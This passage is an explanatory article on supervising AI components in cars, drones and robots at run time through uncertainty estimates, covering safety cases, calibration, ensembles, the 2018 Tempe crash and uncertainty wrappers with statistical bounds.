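# Using uncertainty estimates to supervise autonomous systems and manage the dependability of AI components at run time

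## Why do AI components need supervision while they run?

Uncertainty-based supervision is a way to operate cars, drones and robots safely when nobody can show in advance that all their software is right. While the machine runs, it produces an uncertainty estimate, a number for how likely a particular output is to be wrong or how far off it may be. Other software, or a person, acts on that number by slowing the vehicle, discarding the output or switching to a safer behaviour. The approach comes from safety engineering, the discipline behind aircraft certification and railway signalling. Engineers apply it mainly to AI components, the parts of a larger system whose output comes from a model trained on data.

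A pedestrian detector in a car is a typical AI component. It takes in camera images and returns boxes around whatever it recognises as people, and the braking software relies on those boxes. To build it, developers mark the people in a collection of images and adjust the weights of a neural network, often millions of numbers, until its output matches the marks. They never write down what a pedestrian looks like, so the behaviour of such a model is only implicit in its training data, as Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*. Tests on fresh images measure how often the detector fails, but developers cannot tell from them where it will fail next, because there is no written rule to inspect for the flaw. If the detector finds 99 pedestrians out of 100, its developers know that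 it will miss others, but they have no general description of which ones.

### Failure, risk and the safety case

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This includes cases where the system met its specification but the specification was inadequate. A fault, such as a training set with no wheelchair users, produces an error, which is a wrong internal state such as a missing bounding box. The error may or may not lead to a failure, such as the car not braking. Dependability is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It covers safety (no catastrophic consequences), reliability (correct service without interruption) and availability (readiness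 to give correct service). These properties can conflict. For example, a car that stops at every doubtful shadow may be safe but has low availability.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat risk as the product of a harm's severity and its frequency. Safety standards use the risk posed by a function's failure to assign the function an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. For example, a brake controller gets a much higher level than a seat heater.

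Any such judgement holds only for stated conditions. The conditions in which a system is designed to work are called its operational design domain. For example, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at speeds up to 45 mph, and when there was no heavy rain or snow.

The developer then has to argue that the system is acceptably safe within that domain. A safety case is a structured version of this argument, with evidence for each step. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The method they followed calls for 34 pieces of evidence, so the safety case was large even though they kept the operational design domain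 as small as they could. They tested the network and also built SMIRK to check, while it runs, whether its input looks unlike the training data.

### Why testing leaves a gap

More testing may be enough to deal with an unreliable detector when the risks are everyday ones, but dangerous failures have to be so rare that testing alone can't practically confirm it. In commercial aviation, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, or about one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the odds that it will run for the same number of hours again without failing are about even. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a manufacturer would have to test for around a billion hours, or about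 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take more than a century.

A plausible safety target for driverless cars is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is as strict as the aviation figure or stricter. US roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a carmaker might aim for one. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept that. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenth of Germany's present road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

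Authorities can certify aircraft after a feasible amount of testing because they also have other evidence. If engineers who have studied a design in detail are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a failure-free test supports an expectation of about ten further failure-free periods of the same length, roughly ten times as many as the test would support alone. A manufacturer can then start with a small fleet and use each year's record to justify operating for the next. Engineers can't study a neural network in a comparable way. They can read every weight and still not know why the network detects one pedestrian and misses another, so they have no grounds for being 95% confident that it contains no faults.

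An AI component may seldom fail, but evidence about the component alone cannot show that dangerous failures are as rare as its job requires. In this limited sense, it is inherently unsafe on its own. Safety is a property of the whole system, as *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) puts it. A machine-learning failure starts a chain of events that technical, human and social defences can interrupt before anyone is harmed. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in a single video frame does no damage if the tracking software has stored her last position.

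### Putting the safety outside

Bloomfield and Rushby build their approach on this point. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the AI component itself deserve confidence through careful training, analysis and testing. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, developers place little or no reliance on those efforts. They surround the component with simpler systems that check its behaviour in the situations it actually meets and step in when a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby see the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and expect real designs to fall between them. They call the checking software a guard, while researchers who work with uncertainty estimates more often call it a supervisor.

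The dependability perspective works almost perfectly for some machines. One example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can develop both systems to a high integrity level by conventional methods, while assuming almost nothing about the AI.

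Perception is much harder to supervise. Software that checks whether a planned manoeuvre will hit a pedestrian has to know where the pedestrian is. In a car, that information usually comes from the AI component being supervised, and if it is wrong, the check is useless. A simpler system, such as conventional automatic emergency braking, could act as the supervisor, but forward collisions are only part of the danger. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking did not work at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A second detector, built differently, could also help. If each detector fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But independence is hard to demonstrate, since fog or a pedestrian's unusual posture may cause both to fail.

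Uncertainty estimates are a partial solution when a supervisor has no independent view of the road, because it can still act on information about how far to rely on the view it has. But by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, if the estimate itself comes from a trained model, the supervisor is only as well assured as that estimate. Aravantinos and Schlicht observed in 2020 that researchers on object detection commonly cite safety as their reason for estimating uncertainty, but seldom explain what the estimates contribute to the established steps of safety engineering.

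### From design time to run time

AI components need supervision while they run partly because an estimate made during operation replaces a failure probability that engineers would otherwise fix before release. In conventional practice, engineers calculate this probability at design time by tracing each dangerous failure back to its possible causes, giving each cause a probability, and combining those probabilities. Groß and colleagues note that traditional standards do not normally involve estimating failure probabilities while a system is in use.

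A single failure rate hides too much about a pedestrian detector, though it may be enough for a brake valve. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians across a test set might miss 0.1% in daylight and 10% in rain after dark, if one pedestrian in eleven appears in rain after dark. A designer who knows only the average will underestimate the danger on wet nights, while one who plans for the worst case will make the car drive needlessly slowly on sunny afternoons. An estimate for each image lets the car treat the two situations differently.

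Groß and colleagues define uncertainty more strictly than as an estimate of the chance of error. They first define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, justified by the available knowledge at a stated level of confidence. Uncertainty is 100% minus certainty. An uncertainty of 2% at 99% confidence means that the evidence supports, with 99% confidence, a chance of error no higher than 2%. An uncertainty of 100% means that nothing is known about whether the output is correct, not that it is certainly wrong. This lack of knowledge is enough reason for a supervisor not to use the output.

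### Three kinds of uncertainty

What an estimate can capture depends on the source of the uncertainty. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) distinguishes three sources and illustrates them with a camera that sorts objects into cars and pedestrians.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, as a given model represents it. In one example, 60% of the objects that come into view are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else, and studying the camera won't reveal which will come next. A driver faces the same problem with a person waiting at the kerb who may or may not step out.

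Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model that further observation could narrow. In the example, the camera labels 90% of real pedestrians correctly, mistakes 0.5% for cars and misses 4.5%. The engineers do not yet know how it performs on the remaining 5%, so the true rate of correct recognition lies between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on few images of people in long raincoats has this kind of gap, and more such images would help narrow it.

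Ontological uncertainty concerns things missing from the engineers' model of the world. If they assumed that only cars and pedestrians exist, the camera has no proper category for a kangaroo, and more pictures of cars and pedestrians will not add one. Somebody has to notice the omission and extend the model. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether a model is inaccurate or simply wrong.

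A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved both of the last two problems. An Uber test car travelling at about 45 mph was approaching a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle for a while. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The software logged no sensor or system failure during the trip.

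The shifting labels were a visible sign of epistemic uncertainty, and a supervisor could in principle have responded to them. The software's design was a second problem, because it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk and could predict a crossing elsewhere only for someone it had continuously recognised as a pedestrian. Investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An uncertainty estimate attached to each label would not have revealed that omission. Gansch and Adee therefore expect little from tolerance measures built into the vehicle when the uncertainty is ontological, and put more weight on observing the system in use and correcting it.

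### Doubt about the argument

A car can have low uncertainty about every output and still have a weak safety case. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) distinguishes technical uncertainty from assurance uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is unpredictability in how components perform, which includes doubt about a single detection. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument as a whole, including whether its evidence is valid, whether its reasoning holds, and whether both will still be sound after the roads or the software have changed. If all the test images came from one city, the detector's uncertainty estimates may be excellent there while the argument for releasing the car elsewhere is poor.

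Burton and McDermid attribute some of this doubt to incomplete specifications. People's expectations of a car in traffic are too complex and vague for engineers to specify fully, and the unspecified part is hard to test. A more recent standard, ISO 21448, does address hazards that arise without any malfunction, including those caused by the limits of machine learning. It asks developers to search for the conditions that trigger such hazards and argue that few remain undiscovered, but gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for "few".

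Better methods can narrow these gaps. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. They still expect some assurance uncertainty to remain because the system and its environment are complex, and they want developers to keep revisiting the assurance argument and be open about how strong it is.

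### Estimate, judge, respond

Supervision during operation addresses the part of the problem that is visible in individual outputs. The system estimates an output's uncertainty and compares it with the acceptable uncertainty, the highest value at which the output may still be used. If the estimate is higher, the system has to respond, usually by switching to a fallback. For example, the car might assume that a doubtful shape is a pedestrian, or come to a controlled stop. The system repeats this loop for each new image.

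The response can come from a supervisor or an operator. In this field, a supervisor is always software, while an operator is a person who oversees the system on board or from a distance. A supervisor reacts within a fraction of a second, but only in ways its designers planned for. An operator may recognise a situation that nobody planned for, if they have enough time and attention and some sign that help is needed.

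In Tempe the operator had none of these. Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard, a delay the operator could end by taking over. It did not alert her until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and her eyes were off the road until about a second before the crash. Uber told the NTSB that it had built in the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently.

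## How well can a neural network judge its own uncertainty?

A supervisor needs an uncertainty estimate for every output, and the simplest source is the network that produced the output. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) require only that the estimate rise with the likelihood that a classification is wrong or, if the network outputs a quantity such as a steering angle, with the size of the error. It does not have to be a true probability. Developers mostly get it from softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble or a predicted variance.

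### How each method produces a number

A network that classifies images first computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and signpost are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top softmax score, 0.67, serves as the network's confidence, and the uncertainty is 1 minus that score, or 0.33. A supervisor can also use the entropy of the softmax scores, which takes every class into account. Entropy is zero when one class has a score of 1 and highest when all classes have the same score.

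This calculation does not check whether the image resembles the training data. The scores must add up to 1 even when the camera is pointing at a kangaroo, so a network with no class for kangaroos may still give "pedestrian" a score of 0.99.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, estimates uncertainty using a technique normally used only during training. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves this on after training and runs each image through the network many times. Each run uses a different random set of units, so the outputs vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty.

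A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to agree on images like the training images and differ on others, where the training data did less to determine the outputs.

A distance or a steering angle has no classes, so there are no softmax scores to read. With dropout or an ensemble, the supervisor can use the variance of the outputs instead. Developers can also give a single network a second output, σ², which predicts the variance of its own error. During training, they minimise

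(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where μ is the predicted value and y the true one. A large σ² softens the penalty for a big error in the first term but adds a penalty in the second, so the network scores best when σ² matches the squared errors it typically makes on similar inputs. If it predicts a distance of 20 metres with a variance of 4, the standard deviation is 2 metres. Assuming normally distributed errors, the true distance should lie between about 16 and 24 metres 95% of the time. For an unfamiliar input, though, the variance is itself a prediction that the training data may not support.

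### A worked example

Suppose that five ensemble members classify the same image of a figure at the roadside:

| Network | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| **Mean** | **0.60** | **0.30** | **0.10** |

The ensemble's answer is "pedestrian", with a mean score of 0.60 and therefore an uncertainty of 0.40. A car that carried only network 1 would have worked with an uncertainty of 0.10. The entropy of the mean scores is

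−(0.60 log₂ 0.60 + 0.30 log₂ 0.30 + 0.10 log₂ 0.10) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits, so this is a very uncertain result.

Two other measures capture disagreement between the members. The variation ratio is the share of members whose top class differs from the ensemble's answer, here two out of five, or 40%. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean scores minus the average entropy of the individual members, here 1.30 − 1.06 = 0.24 bits. If all five networks had given scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the mean scores and their entropy would not change, but both measures of disagreement would be zero. That pattern would suggest aleatoric uncertainty, for example from an ambiguous image, while disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty.

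### What the estimates cost

Softmax scores need almost no extra computation, because a classifier already produces them. A predicted variance needs one extra output and a different training objective, but only one run per image. Monte Carlo dropout adds little or no training if the network already has dropout layers, but each estimate takes many runs. An ensemble multiplies training, storage and computation by the number of members. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 runs or members worked nearly as well as many more. The variation ratio was an exception, because a small ensemble can produce only a few different values of it, so developers cannot set a precise threshold.

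Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, timed the methods on a desktop processor with a small, 4.7-megabyte steering network. An ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of 50 needed 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128, and the latter is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second. Ensembles are much less practical with bigger networks. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a model for end-to-end driving, cites the need to train several models as a drawback of ensembles that judge driving plans.

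### Ranking errors and stating their frequency

An uncertainty estimate can be good in two ways. It can rank outputs correctly, giving wrong ones higher uncertainty than right ones, or it can be well calibrated, so that the stated error rate matches the observed one.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort test outputs into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

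calibration error = Σ (share of outputs in bin) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a detector has an average confidence of 95% on 600 images and gets 90% of them right. On another 400 images, its average confidence is 70% and it gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

A supervisor that only accepts or rejects outputs needs uncertainty estimates that are well ranked, but not necessarily well calibrated. Halving every estimate would ruin the calibration, but if developers also halved the threshold, the supervisor would make the same decisions. Good calibration without ranking does not help it. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can achieve calibration by reporting the same average for every input. A detector that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence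 has a calibration error of zero, but the supervisor cannot use that confidence to decide which images to reject.

A numerical safety requirement needs calibrated estimates. For example, a car may be allowed to rely on the output "no pedestrian" only when the chance of error is below 2%. If the network estimates 1% but the true chance is 5%, relying on that output violates the requirement, even if the network ranks its outputs well by uncertainty. A low calibration error may still hide such a violation because it averages over all conditions, as a single failure rate does. If the requirement also states how much confidence the evidence must support, engineers can use uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction, which work from outside the network.

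Developers can often improve calibration after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw scores by one number, which they choose to fit a held-out set of images. Dividing the raw scores 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top softmax score from 0.67 to 0.51, but the answer is still "pedestrian".

### Which method makes the best supervisor?

In their 2021 study, Weiss and Tonella compared softmax scores, dropout and ensembles on ordinary and digitally corrupted images of four kinds: handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes, European traffic signs, and ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each threshold using only ordinary images, because developers have no representative sample of the dangerous inputs a system will meet. They chose thresholds at which the supervisor would reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct outputs.

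The system ignores rejected outputs, so the network's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the supervised system works. Weiss and Tonella instead measured the accuracy on accepted images, A, and the share of images accepted, R. They combined the two in a score, S₁ = 2AR / (A + R), which is high only if both are high.

Eight pretrained networks averaged 50% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. A supervisor using the top softmax score and the 10% threshold raised accuracy to 75% on the images it accepted, but it accepted only 54% of all images. It therefore let through 13 or 14 wrong answers per 100 images. It also rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, twice the intended share, because the threshold was set on clean images.

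Every method raised accuracy in most settings, but none was best in all of them. Ensembles ranked highest overall on the three tasks for which Weiss and Tonella trained their own networks. On those tasks, the top softmax score, which takes the least computation of the uncertainty estimates, ranked ahead of every version of dropout.

A year later, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) reran the experiments and added Flipout, a type of Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. This way of representing uncertainty has a sounder theoretical basis, but the Flipout networks ranked last overall, and some never learned to make useful predictions. Weiss and Tonella had swapped Flipout layers into existing designs, so they do not generalize the result to all Bayesian networks. Ensembles ranked first again,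 while softmax and dropout performed about equally.

The ensembles led only with the variation ratio. With the other measures of uncertainty, they ranked about the same as plain softmax or slightly worse. On corrupted digits, the ensemble with the variation ratio accepted 65% of images and was right about 91% of those. With the mean softmax score, it accepted 46% and was right about 96%. The variation ratio gives the higher S₁ score here because S₁ weights accuracy and acceptance equally. An engineer who fears a wrong output more than an unnecessary stop might well choose the mean softmax score, and Weiss and Tonella provide a weighted score for such cases.

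### Tests on driving and robot models

Grewal and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates can predict driving failures, since a wrong classification does not always make a car crash. They trained DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, on sunny-weather images from the Udacity driving simulator. They then evaluated the estimates on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the track. Some happened in darkness or severe weather, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks.

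Grewal and colleagues measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted steering commands. They set an alarm threshold that normal driving would rarely exceed, then looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. An ensemble of ten networks warned of every failure one second ahead and of 88% three seconds ahead. At the cars' speed of 30 mph, three seconds is about 40 metres, which earlier work in the same simulator suggests is enough to avoid the failure. Across all the tests, 79% of the ensemble's alarms were correct, compared with 37% for the best version of dropout.

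Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. But their detailed results show that in severe weather, only 42% of the alarms from ensembles of five or ten were correct, while an ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms. The smaller ensembles are the ones a car could most easily run. The tests covered only one lane-keeping network in one simulator.

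Uncertainty is harder to judge for robot models, because an estimate for the next movement may be a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They averaged the probabilities a model assigned to its chosen commands and compared the average with its success rate on simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack.

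In the models Zollo and Zemel tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. A model may still assign a high probability to a robot's next movement after the robot has knocked a bottle over and the task can no longer succeed. Zollo and Zemel reduced the calibration error by up to about 40% by averaging the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. Recalibrating each direction of movement separately also reduced the error, by almost 20% in some cases. They ran all the tests in simulation, mostly under conditions similar to those in training.

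Aviation researchers are working on similar uses. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes how uncertainty estimates can be used during flight to determine whether a camera-based landing aid is available. It adapts a monitoring method from satellite navigation.

### Do the estimates survive distribution shift?

A good uncertainty estimate matters most in conditions that a car's network has not learned to handle, which is also where the estimate is most likely to be wrong. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

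Lehmann and colleagues recently measured calibration in detail, though on satellite images rather than in driving. They took 16 image models, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error was under four percentage points. Moderate cloud cut accuracy to 34% and the heaviest cloud cut it to 15%, but confidence fell much less. Under moderate cloud, the calibration error reached 40 points for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

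Under heavy cloud, the confidence scores also failed to rank outputs by reliability. Discarding the least confident 10% of outputs made the rest more accurate on clean pictures, but brought almost no gain under heavy cloud. A supervisor that relied on these scores would have rejected some pictures and still passed on mostly wrong answers. Lehmann and colleagues found a possible cause in the models pretrained on satellite images, though the evidence is only correlational. These models' internal representation of a picture changed little when the picture deteriorated, which may have kept the classifier's confidence from falling.

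The problem also affects numerical predictions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Several methods reached that share on familiar data. Under the hardest shift away from that data, every method that had to make predictions for all inputs fell below it.

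Developers can recalibrate a network, but usually only on familiar data. When Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to clean pictures, the error under moderate cloud stayed at 40 points. Developers can add difficult examples to the calibration data, but this helps only as far as the examples resemble the inputs the system later receives. They can also build calibration into training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method that does this and had a lower calibration error than most of its rivals at every level of corruption on two standard photograph collections. This result is relative to other methods, whereas a safety case would need an absolute limit on the error.

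The evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that in the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles stayed calibrated under data shift while recalibration after training fell short. Lehmann and colleagues found only partial gains, and for one model the ensemble made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. But their ensembles were five simple classifiers on top of the same frozen network, which left little room for their predictions to differ. Grewal and colleagues used ensembles of complete networks, which detected every failure in severe weather. Their supervisor's task was also easier, because its score only had to rise above the level of normal driving, not match an error rate.

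Another response is to add a separate detector of unfamiliar input, as the developers of the SMIRK braking system did. Grewal and colleagues included one such detector, SelfOracle, in their comparison. It compresses and reconstructs each camera image, less accurately when the scene is unfamiliar, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. In severe weather, SelfOracle detected 95% of failures, and 72% of its alarms were correct, a higher share than the small ensembles achieved. But it detected only 57% of the failures that faulty networks caused in sunshine, where the images looked normal, while the ensemble of five detected 92%.

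The two approaches miss different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, combined them in four complete systems, including one for driving and one for tracking objects. By rejecting inputs that looked unfamiliar or gave uncertain outputs, they improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. They also found that some modules' scores were only weakly related to errors in the system's final output. For example, a car's detector may give a high uncertainty score to a distant signpost that doesn't affect the route, and a low one to a mistake about the kerb that sends the car off the road.

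## Can uncertainty be estimated from outside the model, with a stated confidence?

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* that a network learns its uncertainty estimates from the same data as its answers, so the same noise and biases affect both. Engineers can instead leave the network unchanged and count how often it is wrong on separate data, under conditions that a car can recognise while driving. Because this estimate comes from a count, they can also state a confidence level for it.

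In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) name two methods that work from outside the model and can give statistical guarantees. Uncertainty wrappers put an upper limit on the chance that a particular answer is wrong, while conformal prediction returns a set of answers that should include the right one. SafeML, another outside method, gives no guarantee but can detect when recent inputs no longer resemble the training data.

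### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. They worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, where most later work on wrappers also took place. A wrapper is software that surrounds an AI component and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each output. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works with any kind of model.

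Kläs and Sembach distinguish three sources of uncertainty, all of which can affect a traffic-sign recogniser built for German roads. Uncertainty from model fit remains even when the recogniser gets good images of German signs, because no trained model is perfect. Uncertainty from input quality arises when rain, darkness or a dirty lens degrades the images. Uncertainty from scope compliance arises because the car may have left the operational design domain, for example by crossing into France.

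To deal with input quality, engineers first list factors that might affect the recogniser and that the car can measure. The measurements can come from a sensor other than the camera, such as a rain sensor, or from a second network trained to spot rain. Engineers then run the recogniser on a training set, note which answers were wrong, and let a standard algorithm build a decision tree. At each branch, the algorithm picks the factor and cut-off that best separate right answers from wrong ones, such as "rain above 2 mm per hour". Each path ends in a leaf, which is a group of situations with a similar error rate.

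The error rates come from a separate calibration set, which must represent the conditions of actual use. Engineers send each calibration image down the tree, count the cases and errors in each leaf, and prune leaves that hold too few cases. While the car drives, the wrapper only reads the current factors, follows one path and looks up the uncertainty at the leaf. An expert can read the whole tree and object if, for example, it gives a lower uncertainty in fog than in sunshine.

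The method also applies to data other than camera images. In the medical study, Jöckel and colleagues wrapped small neural networks that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 donors. Some of the factors they used described a cell's surroundings, such as how many similar cells the same sample contained. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project that applied a wrapper to an existing AI component at IAV, an automotive engineering firm, but gives no results.

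### The bound for one leaf

The observed error rate in a leaf could be low by luck, so the wrapper reports an upper bound instead. If k of n calibration cases in a leaf were errors, the bound u at confidence level CL is the solution of

Σ (n choose i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL, summed over i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is u. At 95% confidence, u is therefore the error rate at which so good a result would occur only 5% of the time. If there were no errors, only the term for i = 0 remains:

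(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Suppose that a small tree for a pedestrian detector has these three leaves:

| Leaf | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Dry, dark | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.85% |
| Rain, dark | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |

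In dry daylight, the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 0.1%, although the detector made no mistakes. With three mistakes, this bound would be 0.26%.

A bound of one in a million would require about three million cases in the same leaf without an error. The formula also requires the cases to be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second produces three million images in 28 hours, but consecutive images show the same pedestrian in the same light. If each encounter with a pedestrian counts once, the detector needs three million encounters in dry daylight without a miss. A tree with 20 leaves needs 60 million encounters to support the same bound in every leaf.

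The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. At 95%, about one bound in 20 may be too low, so the published studies use levels between 99% and 99.99%. Higher levels require more data. With no errors, the bound is about 6.9/n at 99.9% confidence and 9.2/n at 99.99%.

A wrapper can therefore support a requirement such as "wrong in at most 1% of cases", or 0.1% with a lot of data, but not the far lower failure rates required in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby described the same data problem for test driving, but here it applies to each leaf rather than to the whole vehicle, so a designer with a strict target has to rely mostly on other parts of the system to meet it. Cars already on the road can supply more cases, but only as fast as they meet new situations.

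### Adding the chance of being out of scope

The leaf bounds hold only inside the operational design domain. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst about everything outside it, namely that the component always fails there. If p is the bound on the error rate inside the domain and s is the probability of being outside, the total probability of failure is at most

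p (1 − s) + s

The same calculation applies to a single image. If the leaf bound is 0.10% and the probability s of being out of scope is 0.05%, the uncertainty is about 0.15%. If the satellite position shows that the car has left Germany, s is 1 and the uncertainty is 100%, whatever the leaf bound.

Kläs and colleagues show how this affects a safety case with the example of a component that looks for stop signs. It may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the evidence has to support this with 99.99% confidence. If nothing else matters, the component passes a test on 100,000 images of stop signs when it misses no more than 148. The limit is below 200 because of the high confidence level. Further considerations then tighten or relax what the test has to show:

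| Considerations included, each added to those above | Highest error bound the test may give |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance of being out of scope | 0.15% |
| A run-time check that catches at least 30% of missed signs | 0.21% |
| A position check that catches about half of the out-of-scope cases | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

Wrong labels have a surprisingly large effect. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a missed sign. If wrong labels are the only complication, the number of misses allowed in 100,000 images falls from 148 to 63. A label error rate of one in a thousand is hard to avoid in practice, and that alone would make it impossible to support a bound of one in a million.

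The leaf bounds are calculated from counts, but s usually has to be estimated in another way. Kläs and colleagues suggest making a deliberately pessimistic estimate from expert opinion, how often road signs change, and records of where vehicles have driven, so the total is only as reliable as the judgement behind that estimate.

### Several images of the same sign

A car's camera usually captures a sign many times as the car approaches, and combining the model's classifications of those images improves accuracy. Estimating the uncertainty of the combined classification is harder. Multiplying the separate uncertainties is correct only if the errors are independent, and they may not be, since a dirty lens can affect every image.

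In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested ways to handle this. They used 1,307 series of photographs from a German traffic-sign collection, each with about 30 images of one sign, and divided the series into training, calibration and test sets. They added nine kinds of degradation to the images, including rain, haze, backlight, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For the calibration and test sets, they used German weather records and road locations to choose realistic combinations of these.

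A network classified each image in sequences of ten, and the system's answer was the majority vote so far. The network misclassified about 7.9% of single images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average and 3.7% by the tenth image.

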